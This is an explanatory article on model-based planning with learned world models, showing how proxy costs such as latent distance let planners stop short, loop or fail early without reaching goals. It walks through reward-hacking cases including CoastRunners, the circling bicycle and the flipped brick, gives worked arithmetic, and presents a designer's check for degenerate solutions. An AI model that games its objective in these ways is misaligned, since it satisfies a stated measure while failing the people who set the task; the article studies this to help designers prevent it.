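# Planning with learned models: plans that lower the cost without reaching the goal

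## How a planner uses a learned model

Planning with a learned model is a way of controlling a robot or a simulated agent. A neural network learns from recorded experience to predict what an action will lead to. For each new task, the designer supplies a goal, often a picture of the desired situation, and a cost, which measures how far a predicted outcome is from that goal. A search procedure, the planner, uses the network to predict the outcomes of many action sequences and passes the one with the lowest cost to the agent. A low predicted cost does not guarantee that the agent will reach the goal.

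A simple test task, TwoRoom, shows how a plan can lower the cost without reaching the goal. The agent is a dot on a floor plan with two rooms, separated by a wall with one door. It starts in one room and has to reach a given point in the other. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests a standard planner on 100 pairs of start and goal and examines the episodes in which it failed. In one, the dot ended up along a far corner of the room where it had started, in another against that room's far wall, and in a third in a pocket beside the doorway. By the shortest open route, it was still 93, 109 and 83 pixels from the goal, respectively, where 16 pixels would have counted as arrival. Yet when the planner's cost was computed at 1,882 positions spread over the floor, the three stopping places fell among the lowest 5%, 30% and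 3%.

### From an image to an action

The planner in that test works with encoded images rather than the floor plan itself. An encoder network turns the current image into a latent, which in this test is a vector of 192 numbers that should hold what matters about the scene. A second network, called the learned dynamics model or world model, takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent. In practice it often takes the last few latents as well. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a rollout, a predicted course of events for any sequence of actions, without moving the agent. The same encoder turns the goal image into a vector, so the cost can be a distance between two vectors.

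With $o_0$ for the current image, $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the dynamics model and $H$ for the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, the planning problem is

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(z_t,a_t) + C(z_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_0=E(o_0), \quad z_{t+1}=P(z_t,a_t).$$

The terms under the sum are running costs, which are added at every step. The last term is the terminal cost, which depends only on the final predicted state. Planners differ in which of the two they use. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) sets the running cost to zero and uses the squared straight-line distance to the goal latent, $C(z_H)=\lVert z_H-z_g\rVert^2$, as the terminal cost. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the two-room task, sums the distance to the goal over all the predicted steps, so arriving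 late also raises a plan's cost.

In this formula, the constraint uses the model's prediction in place of what would actually happen, and the objective uses a distance between vectors in place of what the designer wants.

Each prediction in a rollout builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. This is a reason to keep the horizon short and not to follow one plan for too long. The usual remedy is receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC): the agent executes only the first part of the plan and takes a new image, and the planner searches again from there. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared this replanning with executing a single plan to the end without new images. Replanning raised success from 74% to 96% in the paper's own two-room task and from 80% to 98% in a maze, but only from 86% to 90% in a pushing task.

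Replanning corrects the starting point of the prediction by replacing an imagined state with a real image, but it does not change the cost function. If the dot sits in a corner where the cost is low, the new search starts there, and the lowest-cost plan it finds may be to stay. Sobal's group replans after every action, but the common setup for TwoRoom executes all 25 planned actions before replanning. With a goal 25 steps away and an allowance of 50 actions, the planner searches at most twice in an episode.

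### One search, step by step

Most of the recent studies search with the cross-entropy method (CEM) and use largely the same settings. The same numbers appear in both *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software platform for such experiments, and *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), which studies why TwoRoom planners fail on distant goals. A plan has five blocks of five actions, and the model predicts one block at a time, so five predictions cover 25 actions. Each action in TwoRoom is a pair of numbers, so a plan is a list of 50 numbers. One search runs as follows.

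1. The planner starts from a bell curve for each number in the plan, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It draws 300 action sequences from these curves.
3. The model rolls out each sequence, and the planner computes the cost of the last predicted latent.
4. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, the elites, and drops the other 270.
5. The mean and spread of the elites define the new curves, and the planner returns to step 2.

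After 30 rounds the planner has scored 9,000 sequences, which takes about half a second on one graphics card. The plan it returns is the mean of the last elites. (The LeWorldModel paper gives 10 rounds for every task except the pushing task PushT; the released code, according to You and colleagues, runs 30 throughout.)

CEM ranks sequences only by their cost, whether they end in a far corner or just short of the door. As the elites become more alike, the curves narrow and the search concentrates on one region of possible plans. If many of the early elites lead into a false dip in the cost, later rounds draw fewer and fewer sequences that lead anywhere else. Maes and colleagues note that CEM is not guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan when the cost has several dips, and that it becomes harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

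Two other kinds of search recur in this literature. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Sobal's group uses, also samples action sequences, but it averages them to form the next plan, with weights that fall exponentially as cost rises. Gradient-based planners compute how the cost would change with each action and repeatedly adjust the actions to lower it. This requires a differentiable model, and the search can stop at a local minimum. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, plain gradient descent solved 28% of PushT problems and CEM solved 86%, both without replanning.

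### The models and the test tasks

Many of the models in question are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPA models. A JEPA model learns to predict the latent of the next image and does not try to reproduce its pixels. This training objective has a loophole. An encoder that gives the same vector for every image makes prediction perfect and the latents useless, an outcome that researchers call collapse. The model families differ mainly in how they close the loophole:

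- LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains encoder and dynamics model together from pixels and adds one penalty that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution. With about 15 million parameters it trains on a single graphics card in a few hours.
- PLDM, the model of Sobal's group, also trains both parts together but needs several penalties.
- DINO-WM takes over a finished image encoder, DINOv2, leaves it unchanged and trains only the dynamics model.

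None of the three learns from rewards or from a description of the task, so each has the advantage that one model can serve any goal that can be shown in a picture. This is also a reason for caution about the cost, because the planner uses the distance between latents as the distance to the goal. LeWM is trained to predict accurately and to give its latents a certain overall spread, but nothing in its training requires places that are far apart in the environment to have latents that are far apart.

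The tasks are small simulations. Wall, from the DINO-WM study, resembles TwoRoom. It has two rooms and one door, and in one variant the wall and door change position between episodes. The table lists the other four tasks with the rule that You and colleagues use to count a goal as reached.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Rule for success |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Move a dot through a door to a point in the other room | Dot within 16 pixels of the goal |
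| Reacher | Bring a two-joint arm into a given pose | Joint error below 0.05 radians |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into a given position and angle | Pusher and block within 20 pixels, block angle within 20 degrees |
| Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and place it at a target | Centre of the cube within 4 cm of the target |

In these evaluations, the start and goal usually come from the same recorded episode, with the goal a fixed number of steps after the start. Because the recorded actions led from the start to the goal, the planner's failures can't be explained by an impossible task.

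### Where a failure can arise

The distance between latents is a proxy cost, meaning the number the planner minimises in place of what its designer wants. A degenerate solution is a plan that does not reach the goal but scores at least as well as every plan that does. Both terms fall under specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. The collapsed encoder is an example from training, since it meets the prediction objective perfectly but has learned nothing. A planner has access to the designer's intention only through the cost, so it can produce degenerate solutions without any intent to cheat.

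The TwoRoom failures only partly fit the definition of a degenerate solution. The cost at the goal is zero, so a plan that the model correctly predicts will end there beats any plan that ends in a corner. Such a plan existed at the start of each episode, because the recorded agent had covered the same stretch in 25 steps, but the first search missed it. Once the dot has moved into a far corner, the goal may be more than 25 actions away. If so, no plan within the horizon reaches it, and the lowest-cost plan available is one that never will. The final position alone does not show which of these problems occurred, and there are four places to look for the cause.

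One source of failure is the cost, which may rank plans wrongly even when every prediction is right. Singh found that beyond a certain distance in TwoRoom, moving away from the goal can lower the cost. There is good evidence that the opening failures come from the cost. When You and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that the planner knew the exact outcome of every candidate, it got trapped slightly more often. With the learned model, using four times as many candidates per round helped very little.

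The search can fail by returning a plan when another plan has a much lower cost. A thorough search can also contribute to failure, because it will find flaws in the cost function that a cursory search would miss.

A learned model's errors matter most when they make a bad plan score well. If the model wrongly predicts that an odd sequence of actions ends at the goal, that sequence gets an excellent score and the planner selects it. This is called model exploitation. According to *Stuck in Place* (2026), a planner that optimises against a learned model "seeks out the model's errors". The same study describes a less dramatic version, in which a prediction error and a gradient-based planner that starts each search from its previous plan together keep the agent in place each time it replans.

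The last component is the goal test, which is the rule, classifier or image comparison that decides whether the agent has reached the goal. It is separate from the search in most of these experiments, but every reported success rate depends on it. Sobal and colleagues accept a distance of up to 1.4 pixels in an image 64 pixels wide, about 2% of the width. The 16-pixel limit in the table is about 7% of an image 224 pixels wide, so a dot that stops between these two limits would pass only the second test. A test can also reject an agent that has reached the goal. On Reacher, a rule that compares raw shoulder angles fails an arm in the right pose if the shoulder has made one full extra turn.

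## Checking whether a plan that never arrives can be the cheapest

A designer can examine the cost on its own by assuming that the model predicts every outcome correctly, the search always returns the plan with the lowest cost, and the goal test makes no mistakes. If the agent would still miss a goal that it could have reached, the cost has a degenerate solution. A designer can often check for one with arithmetic on paper before training a model.

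Most of the published cases come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They apply to planners too, because a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that the reversal leaves the best policies unchanged for plain sums, discounted sums and averages of step costs. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.)

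### The procedure

1. Write down everything that affects a plan's total: the running and terminal costs, any discount on later steps, the number of steps, the events that end an episode, and whether costs continue after arrival.
2. Find the cost of the cheapest plan that arrives, beginning with the most distant start that the task allows.
3. Find the cost of a plan that stands still, one that goes round in a loop, one that stops short of the goal, and one that ends the episode early by failing.
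4. Compare each of these with the cheapest plan that arrives. If any of them costs the same or less, change the cost and repeat the check.

Step 1 matters because designers often leave parts of the cost unstated. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount, termination conditions and step length.

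Step 2 can be as hard as the planning problem itself, but a recorded demonstration that reaches the goal settles some cases. The designer can rule out any plan that costs more than the demonstration, because it also costs more than the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal. If a plan never arrives but costs less than the demonstration, the question stays open, since a better route to the goal may cost even less. In tests like TwoRoom, the recorded episode provides such a demonstration.

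Knox and colleagues used the published driving rewards to compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten reward functions had enough detail for the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total. The comparison required no training or simulator.

The four plans in step 3 are common bad plans, but the list is incomplete. On a small map, a designer can check every plan that misses the goal by deleting the goal and computing the lowest-cost plan on what remains. On a larger problem, the planner will sometimes produce a bad plan that nobody thought of. For such cases, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the bad trajectory just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour and scoring both versions. If the original scores better, the reward function probably has a loophole.

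### Standing still and stopping short

Many controllers penalize effort, to save energy or keep movements smooth. If effort is the only cost, the best plan is to do nothing, because any movement has a cost above zero. The obvious fix is to add a penalty for the distance left to the goal at the end of the plan. The best plan then moves toward the goal, but it may still stop short.

Take a goal 10 units away on a straight line and a plan of $T$ steps. Let the cost be $w$ times the squared remaining distance plus $r$ times the sum of the squared step lengths. A plan that covers a distance $x$ spends least effort by dividing it into equal steps of $x/T$, which brings the effort charge to $T \cdot r(x/T)^2 = rx^2/T$. The total is

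$$J(x) = w(10-x)^2 + \frac{r x^2}{T}.$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $-2w(10-x) + 2rx/T = 0$, and the best plan covers

$$x^* = \frac{10\,w}{w + r/T}.$$

With $w=1$, $r=10$ and $T=5$, the plan stops at 3.3 and has a cost of 66.7, compared with 100 for standing still and 200 for going all the way to the goal.

As long as the objective penalizes effort, $x^*$ stays below 10 for any weight $w$. A larger $w$ narrows the gap, as does a longer plan, which spreads the effort over more steps. Stopping within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the goal requires $w \geq (r/T)(10/\varepsilon - 1)$. In this example, stopping within half a unit requires a weight of at least 38 instead of 1.

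Replanning helps in this example. With each new search, the agent covers a third of the remaining distance, so after eight complete plans it is 0.4 units from the goal. After two searches, the most that the common TwoRoom setup allows, it would still be 4.4 units away.

The result is worse if effort is penalized in proportion to distance rather than to its square. The cost of moving $x$ towards a goal at distance $d$ is then $w(d-x)^2 + rx$, which is lowest when the remaining distance is $r/(2w)$. With the same weights, the agent stops 5 units short. From there, the cost of moving a further $x$ is $25 + x^2$, so every later search returns a plan to stay put.

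For a planner that works with latents, the weights are hard to choose by intuition. Effort has a physical meaning, but the distance between two latents has no unit, and its scale can change whenever the encoder is retrained. Georgiev and colleagues argue for costs that correspond directly to physical quantities such as time or energy, which they call truecost, but latent distance is not such a cost. LeWorldModel's planner avoids the trade-off because its cost has no effort term.

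### Looping under a discount

If every step has a cost, a plan that never reaches the goal has an infinite total cost over unlimited time. Reinforcement learning usually avoids infinite totals by multiplying each step's cost by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every earlier step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost 20 steps ahead counts for about 12% of its value. The total cost of never arriving is then finite, and it may be lower than the cost of arriving.

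Georgiev and colleagues give an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0, the goal is 5, and each action moves the agent one position left or right, except that stepping left at position 0 leaves it there. A step from position $x$ costs $x+1$, so the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each step left at position 0 costs 1. An agent that keeps stepping left has a total discounted cost of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, while going to the goal costs $1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 4\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4$.

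| Discount factor | Staying at 0 forever | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.00 | 8.62 |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 11.43 |
| 0.95 | 20.00 | 13.11 |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 14.60 |
| 1 (no discount) | infinite | 15.00 |

The two plans cost the same at a discount factor of about 0.916. Below that value, the best policy never leaves the start. No step costs less than 1, so no other way of avoiding the goal has a lower cost than staying at the start. Comparing these two plans is therefore enough to determine whether the best policy from this start reaches the goal.

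The result for one start does not settle the question for other starts. At a discount of 0.9, an agent at position 1 has a total cost of 11.00 if it goes back to 0 and stays there, and 11.59 if it goes to the goal. From position 2, going to the goal has the lower total, at 10.65 against 12.90. Tests only from starts near the goal would not reveal the problem, so step 2 of the procedure begins with the most distant start.

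Suppose a planning problem has one policy that reaches the goal at a finite total cost and another that leads into a cycle. The paper's general result is that, for every such problem, there are positive step costs and a discount factor for which the policy with the lowest discounted cost never reaches the goal. The proof adds up the discounted costs of the laps around the cycle. If one lap takes $N$ steps and has a discounted cost of $\bar c$, each further lap adds $\gamma^N$ times the cost of the one before, so endless looping has a total discounted cost of $\bar c/(1-\gamma^N)$. This total is finite, so high enough step costs on the way to the goal will exceed it.

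This shows only that discounting can fail. If every step costs 1, a plan that arrives after $M$ steps costs $(1-\gamma^M)/(1-\gamma)$, which is always less than the $1/(1-\gamma)$ of never arriving. Never arriving can have the lower cost when steps towards the goal cost more than steps in the loop, as when the route leads uphill or through a narrow passage. Even with equal step costs, the difference can be tiny. With a discount of 0.9 and a distance of 100 steps, arriving lowers the total cost of 10 by less than 0.0003, which a real search could easily miss.

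A discount close to 1 makes this failure less likely, but Georgiev and colleagues regard that as a heuristic. They prefer to drop the discount and stop adding costs once the goal is reached, which gives every endless loop an infinite total cost. Even without a discount, the problem can return if the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead. With a lookahead of fewer than 15 steps, staying at 0 again has the lower total cost.

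### How large an arrival bonus has to be

Another way to keep totals finite is to minimise the average cost per step. Georgiev and colleagues apply this to an agent that repeats the same task forever, receiving a bonus and starting again from the beginning each time it reaches the goal. Some loop that avoids the goal may have a lower average cost than the route to the goal, so the bonus has to be large enough to offset the difference.

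Let the cheapest route to the goal cost $L$ and take $S$ steps, counting the return to the start as a step. Let $c$ be the average cost per step of the cheapest loop that avoids the goal, and $B$ the bonus. Arriving again and again is the better plan if

$$\frac{L-B}{S} < c, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad B > L - cS.$$

In the example with six positions, $L=15$, $S=6$ and $c=1$, so the bonus must exceed 9.

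A bonus can also be too large. The agent collects it once per trip, so a high bonus favours quick trips, even costly ones. Suppose the cheapest route takes 10 steps and costs 10, while a shortcut takes 5 steps and costs 20. With a bonus of 40, the cheap route averages $(10-40)/10 = -3$ per step and the shortcut $(20-40)/5 = -4$, so the shortcut is better by this measure. In general, the cheapest route stays the best choice against a shorter one with cost $L'$ and $S'$ steps only if

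$$\frac{L-B}{S} \le \frac{L'-B}{S'}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad B \le \frac{SL' - S'L}{S-S'}.$$

Here the limit is 30. Longer routes give lower limits on the bonus by the same inequality. The paper states that beating the loops and beating the other routes are together necessary and sufficient. However, its printed formula for the limits does not follow from the inequality and gives a pure number where a cost is needed, so it is safer to calculate from the inequality.

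If no step has a negative cost, a bonus of exactly $L$ meets all of these limits. The lowest-cost route then averages zero. Other routes cost at least $L$, so they average zero or more. Loops also average zero or more, and a loop with zero cost would tie with the lowest-cost route. But $L$ is the answer to the planning problem, and it differs from start to start. A fixed bonus that suits a nearby goal may be too small for a distant one.

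### Looping for rewards along the way

A designer who worries that the agent will not find the goal may reward it for getting closer. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and not penalised on the way back.

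Klassen (2016) gives a small example of the mistake in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides that quotes the bicycle experiment. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each step between them earns −1, and the final step into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right and a step back now together earn $(-1+3)+(-1) = 1$. Going straight to the goal from the position farthest from it earns 106, and an agent that shuttles between two positions earns more than that after a little over 200 steps.

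OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for their progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

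In both cases, calculating the reward for a single lap would have exposed the problem. If a lap earns a net positive reward and returns the agent to where it began, repeating it for long enough will earn more than any plan that finishes. The designer of the boat task would also have had to notice that the targets come back, which is the kind of detail required in step 1 of the procedure.

### Why potential-based rewards remove profitable loops

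Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, for example the negative of its distance to the goal. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without a discount this is simply the rise in potential, so a step away from the goal costs as much as the step towards it earned. Over a plan of $n$ steps the additional rewards add up to

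$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. A loop starts and ends in the same state, so without a discount the sum is zero. In Klassen's example, a step right and a step back now earn $(-1+3)+(-1-3) = -2$, as they did before the designer added anything.

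With a discount, the additional rewards over a single lap need not sum to zero. Over unlimited time, however, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ goes to zero as long as the potential is bounded, so the additional rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every plan from the same start and cannot change the plans' order. The 1999 paper also proves a converse: any additional reward that does not have this form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, read the boat's targets as rewards for progress that no potential could produce. A potential would have to fall again somewhere on each lap, and the boat would lose what it had gained.

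Designers do not always take this precaution. In the review by Knox and colleagues, 13 of the 19 driving publications clearly rewarded not only the outcome but also behaviour meant to help achieve it, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Eight of the 13 were among the ten publications studied closely, and none of those eight gave a reason to think the added rewards would leave the best policy unchanged.

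Potential-based rewards rank plans in the same order as the original cost, so any mistakes in that cost remain. The method removes only the loops that the additional rewards created. In the example with six positions and a discount of 0.9, staying at the start still has a cost 1.43 lower than reaching the goal, whatever potential the designer adds.

It also depends on what happens when an episode ends. The potential of the last state remains in the sum, so an agent that crashes close to the goal keeps the reward for having come close. To prevent this, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode, whether by success or failure.

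The leftover term matters even more for planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead. Without discounting, the additional rewards over $H$ steps sum to $\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is the negative distance to the goal, this sum is the starting distance minus the final distance, so maximising it is the same as minimising a terminal cost on distance. A planner rewarded for progress in this way will not circle like the bicycle, but it will still stop in a far corner of TwoRoom if the measured distance is low there.

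Finally, the method was designed to speed up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these additional rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but starts with value estimates based on the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good. If that guess equals the true value of every state, the learner has almost nothing left to learn. The potential still cannot change which plan is best.

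### Ending the episode early

A penalty for every step encourages an agent to finish quickly, but if an episode can also end in failure, the agent can avoid further penalties by failing quickly. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* when they trained agents to outperform human demonstrations on several cost measures at once. Some of their agents learned to end the episode early, because a shorter episode contains fewer states that add to the cost.

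They explain it with an example in which every state costs 10 except successful completion, which costs nothing.

| Trajectory | States that cost 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration, successful | 4 | 40 |
| Slow success | 6 | 60 |
| Quick failure | 3 | 30 |

The quick failure has a lower total cost than the slow success and even the demonstration. Their remedy is to pad short trajectories by adding a fixed cost for each state missing from a set length. If the set length is seven states, the length of the slow success, the failure is missing four. Padding at 10 per state raises its total to 70, which is more than the slow success costs. At 5 per state, the failure would total 50 and still cost less than the slow success. The two are equal at 7.5, so the padding has to be larger than that.

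The paper's rule pads every short trajectory, including successful ones. With a padding cost of 10, a success as quick as the demonstration would cost 60, the same as the slow success, so the cost would no longer favor finishing quickly. Padding only the failures avoids this problem. A single penalty for failure also avoids it, but in this example the penalty has to exceed 30, the difference in cost between the slow success and the quick failure. The penalty has to be larger for more distant starts, because success takes longer from there.

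When success is uncertain, a penalty that is just large enough to change the order may still be far too small. Knox and colleagues propose a test for this case. They compare the parked car with a gamble that ends in a successful trip with probability $p$ and in a crash otherwise, and they look for the $p$ at which the two have the same expected reward. The equivalent for costs is

$$C_{\text{idle}} = p\,C_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{crash}}.$$

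If staying put costs 100 and a success 60, a designer who wants the agent to set off only when at least 99 trips in 100 succeed needs a crash to cost 4,060. The published driving rewards were nowhere near strict enough. None of the nine required safer driving than the authors' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious of them would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, to which road safety standards do not apply.)

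Knox and colleagues also discuss the objection that, with high penalties, an agent that still drives badly may learn not to move at all. They answer that a designer can start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The objection does not apply to a planner with a perfect model, because it can learn the penalty for a crash without crashing.

A planner like the one in TwoRoom cannot lower its cost by ending early, because all its candidate plans have the same number of steps. Ending early can lower the cost if the model also predicts when an episode ends and the planner stops adding costs at that point.

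### Rewards for part of the task

Designers may be tempted to reward each stage of a long task separately. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers added rewards for earlier stages. The final version gave 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. Further rewards rose smoothly as the arm approached the brick and as the brick approached its place.

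They had several failures before reaching this version. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward was based on the position of the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down without grasping it. They add that a fuller description of a stack would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

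Flipping the brick may not have been a degenerate solution of the whole task. Popov and colleagues report only the reward values from their final version, which the arm earned at each of an episode's 150 steps. At those values, and ignoring any discount, a flipped brick that counted as a grasp from the first step to the last would earn 37.5. A stack finished by step 112 and left standing would earn more. If the earlier versions used similar values, a perfect search would have stacked the bricks, and the arm flipped the brick because its learning method found that plan first. In either case, the reward for the grasping stage was wrong. The procedure should therefore check, for each stage, whether some plan earns the stage's reward without completing it.

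The same arithmetic applies to another of their failures, in which the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it because letting go ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. With the final values, letting go loses 0.25 per step during the interruption and gains 0.75 per step once the brick is stacked, compared with holding on. It therefore increases the total reward if the stack stands for more than a third as long as the interruption. A planner would let go if its horizon extended past the interruption, but not if it ended during it.

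Popov's group also found a way to train without rewards for stages. They started episodes at random points along successful attempts by an already trained agent, so some episodes began with the stack almost complete. The plain reward for a finished stack was then enough, and the agent learned the full task within a million steps in every training run. The method needs successful attempts from a trained agent or a human demonstrator, but it makes the search easier without adding anything to the reward that the agent could exploit.

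## Why a stronger search finds these plans

Searching more plans can only lower the lowest cost found. If $A$ is a set of plans and $B$ is a part of it, then

$$\min_{a\in A} c(a) \;\le\; \min_{a\in B} c(a),$$

because every plan in $B$ is also in $A$. The inequality is about the cost that the planner computes, so it holds whether or not that cost matches what the designer wants. Suppose $B$ contains no degenerate solutions but the rest of $A$ does. A planner that only ever looks at $B$ will work well, and nobody will notice the flaw in the cost. A planner that searches all of $A$ thoroughly will, apart from ties, return a plan that never arrives.

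Several common methods unintentionally guard against these plans by restricting the search. An agent that imitates recorded behaviour stays close to the recorded actions. A gradient-based planner stops at a nearby local minimum. A few action sequences sampled from a bell curve centred on zero will rarely contain a long run of extreme actions. Success with these methods alone is therefore weak evidence that a cost will work under a stronger search.

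### Exact search in machine translation

No planner can try every sequence of continuous actions, but in machine translation an exact search is possible. A translation model gives every possible output sentence a probability, the product of the probabilities of its words, and a search looks for the most probable sentence. The usual method, beam search, builds sentences word by word and keeps only the best few partial sentences at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds the most probable sentence. Every added word lowers the probability, so the search can safely drop a partial sentence once it is less probable than the best complete sentence found so far.

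They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one partial sentence) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced usable translations only because it failed to find these empty outputs. When it kept 100 partial sentences instead of ten, it missed the most probable translation slightly less often, for 53.6% of sentences, and BLEU fell because the translations became too short. With a better translation model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

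Even a perfectly trained model can give a bad output the highest probability, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet*. Good translations share their probability among many wordings, while a typical bad output, such as an empty sentence or a copy of the input, has only one form. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are faulty and spread evenly over 10 bad outputs, then each bad output has probability $\varepsilon/10$ and each good one $(1-\varepsilon)/20$. A bad output is therefore the most probable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds one third. For a long text with $2^{100}$ good versions, the threshold drops to about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. With $\varepsilon$ just above that threshold, random sampling would almost never produce a bad output, but an exact search would return one every time. When Yoshida and colleagues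 ran exact searches on real models, the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of source sentences in a Chinese–English translation model and 70.7% of prompts in LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023.

Translation involves no agent and doesn't predict the effects of actions, so it resembles planning with a flawed cost rather than a flawed dynamics model. The score is the probability of a sentence, but the aim is a good translation, and the highest-scoring sentences can be poor translations.

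### Which proxies no search can exploit

A designer might hope for a cost that is imperfect but safe under any search. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove when such a proxy exists in reinforcement learning. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

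$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ looks like an improvement by the proxy's measure but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, since no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but has a lower true reward.

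Whether a proxy is safe also depends on what the robot can do. If it can only do nothing, clean the attic or clean the whole house, even the attic-only proxy is safe. The proxy values are 0, 1 and 1 and the true values are 0, 1 and 3, so the proxy never reverses the true order of two options. Adding the option of cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen makes this proxy hackable again.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same value or rank them exactly as the true reward does. The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the (discounted) number of times the policy takes that action there:

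$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Both values are therefore linear in the visit counts $F^{\pi}$, and each rises fastest in one fixed direction. If the two directions differ, some small change in the visit counts raises the proxy and lowers the true value, and such a change is always possible within an open set. Considering only policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because each of those sets also contains an open set.

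The result reverses when the set of policies is finite. For every true reward, there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.) A CEM planner also compares a finite set, the 9,000 sequences of one search. But the theorem only guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists for a given set. It gives no reason to think that latent distance is that proxy, and each search draws a different set.

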